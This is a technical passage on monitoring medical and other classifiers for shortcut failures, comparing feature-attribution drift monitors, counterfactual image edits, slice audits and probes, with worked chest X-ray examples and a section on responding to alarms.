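Prediction-powered monitoring would still detect this failure with a few true labels. Both synthetic error rates in its formula are zero, so its estimate is the error rate on the cases with true labels, which rises from 20% to 50%. Detection therefore takes about as many true labels as it would without the synthetic ones.

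## Do feature attributions show which cues a model is using?

A feature attribution measures how much one feature contributed to one prediction. If the scanner marker has large attributions and the lungs have attributions near zero, the classifier is relying on the marker. Tests on inputs, outputs and errors don't show this reliance, so several monitoring tools raise an alarm when attributions change. But a classifier that relies on a shortcut can fail without any change in its attributions.

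### Shapley values

The most widely used attributions are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For a classifier, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction for one input and the average prediction.

Suppose a model predicts the risk of pneumonia from two features, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent:

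risk = 0.1 + 0.6 × marker + 0.2 × diseased lungs

Half of the reference images have the marker and half show diseased lungs, so the average prediction is 0.5. For an image with the marker and healthy lungs, the prediction is 0.7. To divide the difference of 0.2, one works out the average prediction when only some of the features are known:

| Known features | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
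| Marker | 0.8 |
| Lungs | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.7 |

Revealing the marker first raises the average from 0.5 to 0.8, and revealing it after the lungs raises it from 0.4 to 0.7. The marker's Shapley value is the mean of these two changes, +0.3. The value for the lungs is −0.1, and the two values add up to 0.2, the difference between the starting average of 0.5 and the final 0.7. When Shapley values are computed this way for a linear model, a feature with coefficient a, value x and mean μ has a Shapley value of a(x − μ).

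In other models, the change can depend on the order in which the features become known, so the Shapley value averages over all orders. For feature j out of p features,

S_j = Σ |T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p! × (v(T and j) − v(T))

where T runs over every set of the other features, |T| is the number of features in it, and v(T) is the average prediction when the features in T are known.

Shapley values depend on the method used to fill in the unknown features. Interventional Shapley values, used above, take them from a fixed sample of background data, regardless of the known features. Conditional Shapley values take them only from background cases that match the known features. In the marker example, 80% of images with the marker show disease, so knowing that the marker is present makes diseased lungs more likely. Using conditional values therefore raises the average in the second row of the table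 to 0.86, and the Shapley values become +0.42 for the marker and −0.22 for the lungs, although the model and the image are the same.

### Monitoring the ranking of features

One way to monitor attributions is to check whether the most important features are still the same. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2021), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe a commercial service that does this with a score called NDCG, best known as a measure of search rankings:

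NDCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1) ÷ Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

Here fᵢ is the feature that ranks i-th in the training data, f′ᵢ is the feature that ranks i-th in recent data, and a is a feature's overall attribution in the training data. The score is 1 if the order hasn't changed, and the service raises an alarm if the score falls below 0.9. Suppose the training attributions are 0.3 for the marker, 0.2 for the lungs and 0.1 for age.

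| Order in recent data | NDCG | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Marker, lungs, age | 1.00 | No |
| Lungs, marker, age | 0.92 | No |
| Lungs, age, marker | 0.87 | Yes |
| Age, lungs, marker | 0.79 | Yes |

The formula gives more weight to features that mattered most in training, so a swap between two minor features has little effect on the score. But even a swap between the top two doesn't trigger an alarm in this example. The score uses the recent attributions only to rank the features, so it would stay at 1 if the attribution for the lungs fell from 0.2 to 0.11.

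Nigenda and colleagues say that attribution drift can give early warning of a loss of accuracy, but they don't report the power or false alarm rate of this monitor. Their case study of alarm accuracy covers a measure of bias between groups, not attribution drift. The service, run by Amazon's cloud business AWS, computes its scores from Shapley values, the only attribution method AWS lists for it. According to AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, the company closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026 and plans no new features, though existing customers can keep using it.

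### Explanation shift

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2025) compares the attributions themselves instead of their ranking. Its detector is a classifier two-sample test, in which a second classifier is trained to distinguish reference cases from new cases using only their attributions. If the second classifier's AUC is clearly above 0.5, its coefficients show which attributions changed.

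One experiment used a model trained to predict the product of two independent features. The correlation between the features was then raised from 0 to 0.2, and Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) tests compared 50,000 cases from before the change with 50,000 from after it. The tests on the two features gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, so they did not detect the change. The tests on the two features' attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷.

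The attributions changed because each one depends on both features. When the two features are independent and average zero, the expected product is still zero if only one of them is known, so each feature's attribution is half the product. At a correlation of 0.2, the product averages 0.2 instead of 0, and each attribution averages 0.1.

This shows that attributions can reveal a change that single-feature tests miss, but the p-values are tiny largely because the sample is large. Comparing the two correlations directly would also have detected the change, because they differ by about 32 standard errors. With a batch of 100 cases and a large reference sample, the difference would be only about two standard errors. A test on the model's predictions should also detect the change, since the two attributions add up to the prediction, and the paper's summary table lists output tests as detecting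 this kind of shift. The shift was probably benign, because the right answer was still the product of the two features.

Monitoring attributions can also avoid false alarms. In another experiment, Mougan and colleagues added a third feature unrelated to the target, then raised its values by one standard deviation. A KS test on that feature detected the change, but the attributions and predictions showed no significant difference. A feature that doesn't affect the prediction has an interventional Shapley value of zero, even when its values change.

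This protection can disappear if the model uses the feature even slightly. In a linear model, the interventional attribution a(x − μ) is the feature shifted and rescaled. The KS test depends only on the order of the values, so it gives the same p-value for the attribution as for the feature, whether the coefficient is 10 or 0.0001. A monitor meant to ignore unimportant features needs a threshold on the size of the change as well as on the p-value.

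Attribution tests can also raise alarms about harmless changes. Mougan and colleagues trained a model to predict the sum of two features, one ranging from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2, then swapped the ranges. The attributions changed, but the distribution of predictions did not. The model was as accurate as before because the right answer was still the sum of the two features, though Mougan and colleagues present detecting this change as an advantage over output tests.

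### Results on real data

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025), a doctoral thesis, tests the detector on US census data. In one experiment, the model was trained to predict income using data on white people only, and the new data contained a growing share of Black people. The table shows the correlation between each monitor's statistic and the size of the shift, where 1 is perfect. The first column of figures is for an artificial dataset in which the correlation between two features rises from 0 to 1.

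| What the monitor compared | Artificial data | Census, logistic regression | Census, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, by classifier test | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Attribution rankings, by NDCG | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Predictions, by Wasserstein distance | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, by classifier test | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Inputs, by KS test | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Inputs, by classifier test | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

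(The Wasserstein distance is how far one would have to move the predictions, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.)

The attribution test did well in all three cases, while NDCG often levelled off once the new group made up 20% to 40% of the data. But comparing the predictions worked almost as well, and ordinary KS tests on the inputs did at least as well on the census data. These correlations are also weak evidence of how well a method would work as an alarm. A statistic can rise steadily with the size of a shift and still be too noisy to detect a small one, and a larger shift isn't necessarily more harmful.

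Attributions may be more useful for working out how a shift affects a particular model. The thesis used models trained on 2014 data from California and compared that data with 2018 data from California, other states and Puerto Rico. The 2018 data from California differed least, and the data from Puerto Rico differed most. For Puerto Rico, the attributions that differed most were those for place of birth when the model predicted income and those for citizenship when it predicted employment. In other tests, shifts that changed the attributions of more complex models did not affect decision trees with only one or two levels of questions. A test on the inputs alone can't show these differences between models because it would give the same result for every model.

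### Why attribution monitors miss the marker failure

If the model and the background data are fixed, a case's exact attributions depend only on its inputs. So a test on attributions, like any monitor without labels, can't detect a change in P(Y|X) if P(X) stays the same. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that their method can't predict a loss of accuracy.

In the marker example, the marker and diseased lungs occur together less often after the wards move, but the attributions may not show this change in the inputs. Suppose the classifier gives a risk of 0.8 to images with the marker and 0.2 to images without it, regardless of how the lungs look.

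| Image | Share before | Share after | Marker's value, interventional | Marker's value, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker and disease | 40% | 25% | +0.3 | +0.21 |
| Marker only | 10% | 25% | +0.3 | +0.39 |
| Disease only | 10% | 25% | −0.3 | −0.39 |
| Neither | 40% | 25% | −0.3 | −0.21 |

With interventional Shapley values, the marker's attribution is +0.3 for half of the images and −0.3 for the other half, both before and after the move. The lungs' attribution is always zero. The attributions do not change, even though accuracy falls from 80% to 50%.

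This happens because interventional attributions leave out whatever the model ignores, which is also why they avoided a false alarm about the unused feature. Leaving out an ignored feature helps when it is irrelevant to the right answer, but here the classifier ignores the lungs, which would show that the marker has stopped working.

Other passive monitors, which only observe the data and the model's output, also miss the failure unless they test the marker and the lungs jointly. A joint test requires a measurement of the lungs that doesn't come from this classifier.

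The attributions revealed the shortcut before anything went wrong. The marker's attributions of +0.3 and −0.3 differ by 0.6, which is exactly how much the predicted risk changes when someone edits the marker and reruns the classifier. An engineer who saw this during development would have had good reason to worry. A drift monitor raises no alarm because the classifier already relied on the marker in the reference period, so the monitor treats that reliance as normal. Reading the shortcut from attributions also assumes that the marker is a named feature. In an image, the marker is a group of pixels, and Mougan and colleagues leave open whether their method works for images or text.

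The monitor has more information when the model also uses the lungs. For the two-feature model at the start of this section, the marker's attribution is +0.3 or −0.3 and the lungs' is +0.1 or −0.1. Each attribution still has the same distribution after the move, but the two have opposite signs on 50% of images instead of 20%. To detect this change, the second classifier has to be able to learn interactions between the attributions, just as a classifier test on the inputs has to learn interactions between the inputs. This rules out the logistic regression that Mougan and colleagues used in most of their experiments.

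Conditional Shapley values can detect the failure even if the classifier ignores the lungs. They attribute less to the marker when the lungs suggest the same prediction, so the failure raises the share of images on which the marker's attribution is +0.39 or −0.39 from 20% to 50%. But they also give the lungs attributions of +0.09 or −0.09, although the classifier never uses the lungs. Conditional values are therefore a worse guide to which features the classifier uses, and they can raise alarms about an unused feature if it was correlated with a used one.

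The choice of software matters too. For tree models, an earlier version of *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) used a form of TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm, that takes its averages from the trees' branches. This form gives zero to any feature the trees never use, so it would miss the failure of a tree model that uses only the marker.

### Stable rankings and falling accuracy

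Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, found that a model's most important features can stay the same even when it performs much worse. They trained random forests and boosted trees on several datasets, then added random noise to the test inputs. They ranked features by the average size of their Shapley values and compared the top-ranked features before and after adding the noise. They repeated the comparison with a surrogate, a simple decision tree trained to imitate the model.

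| Data and noise | Model | AUC before | AUC after | Top five features kept | Surrogate's top five kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, Gaussian | Random forest | 0.947 | 0.846 | 5, same order | 4 |
| Consumer spending, Gaussian | Random forest | 0.870 | 0.870 | 5, same order | 2 |
| Crime rates, uniform | Boosted trees | 0.894 | 0.814 | 4, new order | 2 |

On the synthetic data, AUC fell by 10 points but the top five features stayed the same. The attributions could still be correct, because the frozen model still used the same features after the noise had made them less informative. Zafar and colleagues call this change covariate drift, but adding noise to an input without changing its label also alters P(Y|X). On the consumer spending data, performance hardly changed, so the stable ranking was not misleading.

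Another test changed age and race in COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending by US criminal defendants. Accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points for both the protected and the privileged group. The false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but were predicted to, rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the privileged one. Age was not among the top five features by Shapley value before or after the change, so monitoring only those five would have missed age's role.

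These results seem to conflict with those of Mougan and colleagues, who found attributions very sensitive. The results probably differ because Zafar and colleagues compared only which features ranked highest, while Mougan and colleagues compared the full distribution of values, though neither paper tests this explanation. If noise makes every feature's attributions more variable, the distributions change but the ranking may not. In an experiment that supports this explanation, Mougan and colleagues raised two features by the same amount, and the distributions of the attributions changed but the ranking did not.

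Zafar and colleagues recommend raising an alarm if any one of four signals changes: the Shapley ranking, the surrogate's ranking, a classifier test on the inputs, or a confidence-based estimate of performance. This rule raised an alarm in all 22 of their tests, including those where AUC barely changed. The surrogate kept only two of its top five features on the consumer spending data, where the model performed as well as before, but four on the synthetic data, where the model performed much worse, so it was a poor guide to harm in these two cases. Zafar and colleagues did not test any unchanged batches, and they acknowledge that their approach could cause false alarms and alert fatigue. If four independent signals each had a 5% false alarm rate, at least one would raise a false alarm on 19% of unchanged batches.

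### Comparing two versions of a model

Attributions are better suited to checking whether retraining has changed a model's reliance on a cue. If the old and new versions run on the same inputs with the same background data, any difference in their exact attributions must come from the models.

Mougan and colleagues trained two models on the same inputs but different targets, X₁² × X₂ and X₁ × X₂², plus noise. The inputs, targets and predictions had indistinguishable distributions across the two models, but the distributions of their attributions differed. They present comparing attributions as a way to detect concept shift once new labels are available, because a model trained on the new labels will use the features differently.

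In the marker example, the hospital could train a new version on labelled images taken after the move. The marker no longer predicts the disease, so a good new version would use the lungs. Compared with the old version on the same images, its attributions to the marker would shrink towards zero and its attributions to the lungs would grow. If the marker's attributions stayed large, the new version would still rely on the shortcut.

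Comparing the attributions image by image is safer than comparing their distributions. If the new version treated the marker as evidence against pneumonia, every +0.3 would become −0.3 and vice versa, but the overall distribution would stay the same because half of the images have the marker. The image-by-image comparison would show a change of 0.6 on every image.

The attributions of two model versions will nearly always differ a little, so testing whether they differ at all is of little use. Even models trained on the same data can give different weights to two features that carry similar information. The owner can retrain the old version several times with different random seeds and measure how much the attributions vary. If the old and new versions differ by more than that, it suggests that the new data or a change in the training method has altered what the model relies on.

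### False alarms from noisy attributions

Exact Shapley values for p features require an average prediction for each of 2^p sets of known features. With 20 features, that is about a million sets for each case, so many programs estimate the values from a random sample of sets. If the monitor calculates the values the same way for reference and new cases, the sampling noise mainly makes real changes harder to detect, but any difference in the calculation between the two can cause false alarms.

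Suppose a monitor of a linear model draws a new background sample of 100 cases every day. Each sample has a slightly different mean, which shifts all of that day's attributions for a feature by the same amount. With a batch of 1,000 cases and a large reference sample, a test on the average attribution at the 5% level would raise a false alarm on about 67% of days when the data had not shifted. Using the same background sample for the reference data and every batch removes this error.

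LIME, another attribution method, fits a simple model to randomly altered copies of each case. Mougan Navarro found that LIME detected shifts about as well as Shapley values but took much longer to run, and warned that its unstable explanations could cause false alarms and missed shifts. Zafar and colleagues left LIME out of their experiments because they wouldn't have been able to tell whether a change came from drift or from LIME's randomness.

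Rankings can also change by chance when features are about equally important. If the second and third features are tied, they will swap places in about half of all batches. NDCG barely changes when they swap, because the two have similar weights. But Zafar and colleagues measured order by the share of features in exactly the same position, which falls from 100% to 33% for the top three. A monitor that required even 70% agreement on this measure would raise a false alarm in about half of all batches.

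## What tests find shortcuts that passive monitoring misses?

An active test can separate the effect of the scanner marker from the effects of everything that usually appears with it, which a passive monitor can't do. The test changes the marker, leaves the rest of the image alone and runs the classifier again. It needs no labels because it only compares the new prediction with the old one.

### Editing a cue

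A tester can remove a cue from images that have it, insert it into images that lack it, or swap it between two images. The flip rate is the share of predictions that change. In the marker example, the flip rate is 100% before and after the wards move, even though accuracy falls.

The test therefore shows which cue could cause a failure, but not whether the failure has happened. To find out, the hospital also has to track how well the marker predicts the disease among audited patients.

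| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 100% | 100% |
| Patients with the marker who are sick | 80% | 50% |
| Patients without the marker who are sick | 20% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 50% |

Tracking only the patients with the marker could cause a false alarm. If pneumonia fell from 50% of patients to 20%, the share of marked patients who are sick would also drop to 50%, but the classifier would still be right 80% of the time. The share among unmarked patients would drop to 6%, so the marker would still separate the sick from the healthy. The odds ratio is a better statistic. It divides the odds of disease with the marker by the odds without it. The ratio starts at 16, stays there if the disease becomes rarer, and drops to 1 when the wards move.

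The hospital only has to run the editing test once, unless someone retrains the model or the mix of images changes. It can ignore any cue with a flip rate near zero, because a change in how well that cue predicts the disease has little effect on accuracy.

Counting flipped predictions misses weaker reliance on a cue. If removing the marker lowers a classifier's estimated risk of pneumonia from 0.95 to 0.60, the classifier still predicts pneumonia. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) therefore measures how far the score for the predicted class falls when a cue is removed, whether or not the prediction changes.

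Many of the examples come from chest X-rays. In DeGrave and colleagues' 2021 COVID-19 study, the positive training images came from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones came from a single US hospital. Any difference in format between the two sources therefore predicted the disease. The models lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Besides swapping the laterality markers, the researchers moved the patient's collarbones to the top edge of the image, which raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. The position of the collarbones depends on how the patient was standing or lying and has nothing to do with the infection.

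Image generators can now edit cues that can't be cut and pasted. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, on ten training sets, each with a stronger link than the last between the direction of the X-ray beam and the disease. Their generator, RadCF, then redrew each test image as if the beam had come from the other side. The flip rate rose from 11% for the weakest link to 47% for the strongest. AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the growing reliance.

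### False alarms from unnatural edits

Editing an image to test a cue can change the prediction for reasons unrelated to that cue. A black square over the marker is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and a generator may alter unrelated parts of the image.

The flip rate of 11% in RadCF's mildest case probably has several causes. Some flips may reflect real reliance on the view, because even in that training set, 18% of patients had effusion in one view and 10% in the other. Others may come from edits that changed the disease. In a separate evaluation of RadCF, a second classifier found the original effusion status in only 73% of images after a change of view, though this figure includes the second classifier's own mistakes. Whatever the causes, an owner who used this generator would need to treat 11% as the baseline. With 200 edited images and a 5% false alarm rate, the alarm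 should sound only at about 30 or more changed predictions.

Testing a model on edited images can mislead if the edit changes more than intended. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image-editing tool to add one finding at a time to normal chest X-rays, then ran four existing models on the results. Adding any one finding changed the predictions for all the others. A lung mass, for example, raised one model's predictions for other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles. Cooke and colleagues interpret this as shortcut learning, but radiologists who checked 800 edited images found that the tool had often enlarged the heart too, so a model that reported an enlarged heart in those images was right. This happened in 35% to 50% of images for most findings and 92% for fluid in the lungs. The study compared one original and six edited images per patient but included none that the tool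 had processed without adding a finding, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the tool itself.

Newer editing methods make fewer such mistakes. Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, generate a changed image, then copy the original pixels back everywhere outside a mask. This reduced unwanted changes in protected regions by about 60%. Two readers who didn't know which method had produced each image judged 240 edits, and 93.3% passed. About one edit in 15 failed, which is enough to add several percentage points to a flip rate if failed edits tend to change the prediction.

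The usual safeguard is a control edit, such as the random patch swaps that DeGrave and colleagues used. Xing and colleagues mirrored, shifted and recoloured the originals. Random patches are the closer control because they involve the same kind of tampering as the real edit. When a generator makes the edits, the equivalent control is to have it redraw the image without changing anything. Wang and Lu also discard pairs in which the removal failed, altered other content or left obvious traces. Testers should discard pairs before looking at the predictions, or their choices could bias the result.

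Training on edited images reduces a classifier's reliance on a cue, but it may also teach the classifier to recognise one generator's style, which could help it pass a test that uses the same generator. Xing and colleagues therefore used one version of their generator for training and a separately adapted one for the audit.

### Counterfactual modality attribution

Some classifiers take both an image and a text, such as an X-ray and the patient's notes. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces counterfactual modality attribution, a method for finding predictions that depend unusually heavily on one of the two. Generators edit the image and the text until the prediction changes. The classifier then scores all four combinations of original and edited inputs. The scores below are invented, and a higher score means more support for the original prediction.

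| Image | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.0 |
| Original | Edited | 2.5 |
| Edited | Original | −1.0 |
| Edited | Edited | −2.0 |

Restoring the image alone raises the score by 4.5, from −2.0 to 2.5. Restoring the text alone raises it by 1.0. Restoring both raises it by 5.0, which is 0.5 less than the sum of the two, so the interaction is −0.5. The method compares the two contributions and the interaction with those for a set of reference inputs. At a threshold of 0.10, it flags the case for review if it would rank among the most unusual tenth.

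Hasić and colleagues planted shortcuts in two datasets and trained classifiers that learned to rely on them. One dataset paired images of handwritten digits with text records, and the shortcut was either a small mark in the corner of the image or a line of text naming a site. The other paired chest X-rays with reports, and the shortcut was a hospital's stamp on the image. The table shows the share of cases flagged at three thresholds.

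| Data | Shortcut | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | None | 0% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Digits | Image | 86.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Digits | Text | 61.9% | 73.8% | 81.0% |
| Chest X-rays | None | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Chest X-rays | Image | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.10, the method flagged every image-shortcut case and 73.8% of the text-shortcut cases, with no false alarms. But these figures come from only 15 inputs per group for the digits and 10 per group for the X-rays. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 22% when none of 15 clean inputs is flagged, and as high as 31% when none of 10 is. The threshold suggests a rate of roughly 6% to 8%, because it flags the most unusual tenth and shortcuts made up at most about 4% of the reference inputs.

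The shortcut cases were also easier to detect than those an owner would meet. Hasić and colleagues kept only cases in which the classifier followed the shortcut against the other evidence, and the shortcuts appeared in just 2% to 6% of the training data. The method looks for unusual reliance, so it can miss a common shortcut. In the marker example, the classifier follows the marker on every image, so no image would stand out. Generating the edits takes 45 to 71 seconds per input, so a day's 100 X-rays would take one graphics processor one to two hours.

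### Auditing the cases with a cue

A slice is a group of cases that share some property, such as a cue. If a shortcut fails on a small slice, overall accuracy hardly changes. Suppose a cue appears in 5% of cases and accuracy on those cases falls from 90% to 50%, while accuracy on the other cases stays at 90%. Overall accuracy falls only 2 points, to 88%, and a random audit would need about 1,470 labels to detect the drop reliably.

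An audit of the slice needs ten labelled cases with the cue. If the owner raises an alarm when the classifier is right on six or fewer, the power is 83% and the false alarm rate is 1.3%. At 100 incoming cases a day, collecting these ten takes about two days. A program or person has to recognise the cue in incoming cases, but this is usually much easier than diagnosing the patient.

The saving depends on the failure being severe within the slice. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% would require about 70 labels from the slice, which would take two weeks to collect. The owner also needs to know the classifier's baseline accuracy on the slice, but 1,000 labelled reference cases would contain only about 50 with the cue.

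### Testing many cues

Nobody knows in advance which cue will fail. Running the ten-label audit on each of 100 candidate cues would produce an average of 1.3 false alarms per round. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a round is 72%.

To limit this chance to 5%, a Bonferroni correction sets each audit's false alarm rate at 0.05%. Labeling 20 images per cue and raising an alarm if the classifier gets 12 or fewer right meets that limit and gives 87% power. If each image is used for only one cue, this takes 2,000 labels, which is more than the random audit needed. But if each of the 100 cues appears in 5% of cases, the average image has five of them, so about 400 well-chosen images would be enough. At five minutes an image, a radiologist would still need 33 hours to label them.

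Editing tests need no labels, so the owner can use them first to shorten the list of cues. If only five of the 100 cues have a flip rate clearly above that of the control edit, the owner can audit those five with ten labels each. This takes at most 50 labels, and the chance of any false alarm is about 6%.

Cues that occur together are hard to tell apart in an audit. If portable scanners add both a stamp and a grey border, a failure involving the stamp will also lower accuracy on images with the border, and the audits for both cues will raise an alarm. According to *ICON Decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026), methods that look inside a model for one concept at a time have the same weakness, because they flag concepts that are merely correlated with the outcome or with each other. Editing the stamp and the border separately shows which of them the classifier uses.

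### Cues nobody has named

All of these tests start from a list of suspected shortcuts. One way to extend the list is to leave a whole source of data out of training and test on it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this for text classifiers that detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets. Several datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier could do well by recognising where a text came from. AUC was 0.996 on new texts from the training datasets, and 0.912 when Fomin left one dataset out of training and tested on it.

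Fomin then compared the weight that the classifier gave each feature when trained with and without each dataset. A feature whose weight shrank sharply or changed sign probably identified a dataset rather than an attack. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts, depending on the language model that supplied the features. A hospital group could use the same test by leaving out one hospital or one type of scanner. The method misses any cue that predicts the label equally well in every source.

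Generative models can also suggest possible shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The networks changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also often added or removed laterality markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. These changes show how the two groups of images differ, but a classifier may not rely on those differences, so the researchers tested the markers and the patient's position with separate edits. Counterfactual modality attribution gives a more direct clue because it looks for edits that change the classifier's prediction. In tests with planted marks, the overlap between the edited regions and the marks was 0.97 for digits and 0.84 for X-rays, where 1 is perfect.

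Some shortcuts rely on cues that people can't see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes earlier work in which the same researchers compared the brain-scan regions that mattered for predicting Alzheimer's disease with those that mattered for predicting sex or race. They concluded that the disease classifiers were using these attributes. This comparison can be made without knowing what the cue looks like, but someone still has to suspect sex or race. Overlapping regions are only indirect evidence, since two models can use the same part of an image for different reasons.

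### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

Another way to look for shortcuts is to train a probe, a small model that tries to read a cue from the classifier's internal state. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that it affects the output. Suppose a network's last layer receives two numbers, one for diseased lungs and one for the marker, and computes

score = 3 × lungs + 0 × marker

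A probe could detect the marker perfectly even if erasing it never changed the classifier's score. A monitor that alerts whenever a probe succeeds would then give a false alarm.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, found that a probe could estimate patients' ages from the internal state of an effusion classifier with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the mean. To test whether the classifier used this information as a shortcut, they trained 125 versions of it, encouraging some to represent age and discouraging others. They then checked whether the versions that represented age more strongly also had error rates that varied more with age.

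They repeated this with training data in which age strongly predicted the disease, and with data in which it didn't. A probe could read age about equally well from some versions in each group, but the performance of those versions differed by 47% per decade of age in the first group and by 1.6% in the second, so the probe's success was almost useless for judging the harm.

Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut did not explain why a skin classifier was worse at detecting acne in older patients. This conclusion is less secure, because their results for acne and effusion are too close to support opposite conclusions. The correlation between representing age and unequal performance was −0.18 (p = 0.07) for acne, and they took a correlation of −0.22 (p = 0.016) for effusion as evidence of a shortcut. The method also requires training many versions of a model, so an owner can't apply it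 to a finished product.

More recent work supports the distinction. *Representation Is Not Reliance* (2026) used an automatic search to find visual patterns that served as shortcuts inside a model. The same patterns were still identifiable in a model trained without the shortcut, but weakening them in the first model changed what it relied on. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences where it had to supply the correct one of two names. Removing 15 internal features that responded strongly to particular names left 98% of the answers correct. Features that responded more selectively tended to affect the answers less (r = −0.56). When Munigety changed the wording or the names, the features often responded as before but affected the answers much less, which monitoring their activity would miss.

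Tests that edit a network's internal values can also miss a shortcut. Wang and Lu replaced the internal values at a cue's location with those from an image without the cue. In early layers, this removed most of the cue's effect. From a little over halfway through the network, the replacement usually had little effect because the cue's influence had already spread to other locations. A tester who edited only a late layer could wrongly conclude that the model did not use the cue, so editing the image itself is safer.

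Making a model's explanations look right doesn't guarantee that it will rely less on shortcuts. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, planted shortcuts in pictures of clothing and trained models with a penalty for attributions that fell outside the object. The share of attribution on the object rose by up to 14 points on average, but accuracy without the shortcut's help rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures that showed only the object raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

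They measured reliance directly by subtracting the models' accuracy on images with only the shortcut from their accuracy on images with only the object. This measure can mislead a hospital that uses it on current patients. In the marker example, accuracy is 50% on the lungs alone and 80% on the marker alone, a difference of −30 points. After the wards move, both are 50% and the difference is zero. The classifier would seem to rely no more on the marker than on the lungs, although the flip rate is still 100%.

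## What should be established after an alarm?

An alarm means only that a statistic crossed a threshold. The owner has to find out whether this happened by chance, whether the cause is a fault in the data or a change in the world, and whether the classifier now makes more mistakes. The answers determine the response. An alarm that occurred by chance needs no response, and a data fault usually needs an engineer to fix it rather than a new model.

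### Ruling out chance

The easiest check is to run the same test on a fresh batch. If 5% of unchanged batches raise an alarm, only about 5% of chance alarms will recur. A second alarm doesn't prove harm, because a benign shift or an unrepresentative reference sample will usually cause both alarms.

The owner should fix the size of the second batch in advance instead of testing until the result looks clear. When *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) tested borderline shifts repeatedly as data arrived, 63% of runs ended in a decision, and those decisions were split almost evenly between the two possible actions. An anytime-valid test left borderline shifts undecided but took about 2 to 2.5 times as long on clear ones.

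### Data faults and population change

A music-streaming service predicts which subscribers will leave, and one week the recorded activity of many users drops to zero. They may have stopped listening, which makes them more likely to leave. Or the join that matches users to their listening records may have failed, in which case the users haven't changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, by Leest and colleagues, uses this example to show that the cause of a shift can't be identified from the shifted data alone.

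After an alarm, the pipeline's own records may show whether each join succeeded, how old the data was, and which version of the code computed a feature. If the pipeline also keeps its raw inputs, an engineer can check whether the same input still produces the same feature value.

Without such records, it helps to group related features. Shankar and colleagues describe a model at Meta with more than 10,000 features, most of which had at least one abnormal statistic when performance fell. Engineers searched for the cause for several days without finding it. They then found that the most abnormal group of features included many related to audio, which pointed to a bug in the sound.

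### Why retraining doesn't fix a broken unit conversion

Suppose a classifier uses a cutoff of 38°C to flag patients with a fever, and 200 of every 1,000 patients have a fever. A software update removes a unit conversion, so temperatures arrive in Fahrenheit. The classifier then flags every patient, and the monitor raises an alarm. Retraining on the new data moves the cutoff to 100.4°F.

| | Old model | Retrained model |
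|---|---|---|
| Readings in Fahrenheit | Flags all 1,000 | Flags the 200 with a fever |
| Readings in Celsius again | Flags the 200 with a fever | Flags nobody |

Retraining appears to work until someone restores the conversion, and then the new model misses all 200 patients. Restoring the conversion and keeping the old model would have solved the problem.

A routine test of the retrained model wouldn't reveal this, because the held-out cases are in Fahrenheit too. Shankar and colleagues warn of the same problem at Meta, where fixing a bug often takes longer than the interval between retraining runs, so a model can learn from faulty data before anyone has found the fault. In their example, a new release of an app has no sound, the model retrains on the corrupted audio features, and its performance drops again once the sound is fixed.

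Retraining can still help while a fault lasts. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) simulated a stream of airline data in which some values changed units and others went missing. Retraining after every detected change produced about 327,000 correct predictions, compared with 292,000 for never retraining. But the gap was similar on the original stream (331,000 against 290,000), so most of the benefit was probably unrelated to the fault. The fault lasted until the end of the stream, so the experiment didn't test what happens after a repair.

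### Counterfactual model testing

A confirmed fault may still be harmless, and the owner may have several to choose between. Counterfactual model testing estimates how much each one matters by recreating current conditions on old data whose labels are known:

1. **Find the faults.** Compare the pipeline's records for the reference data and the new batch.
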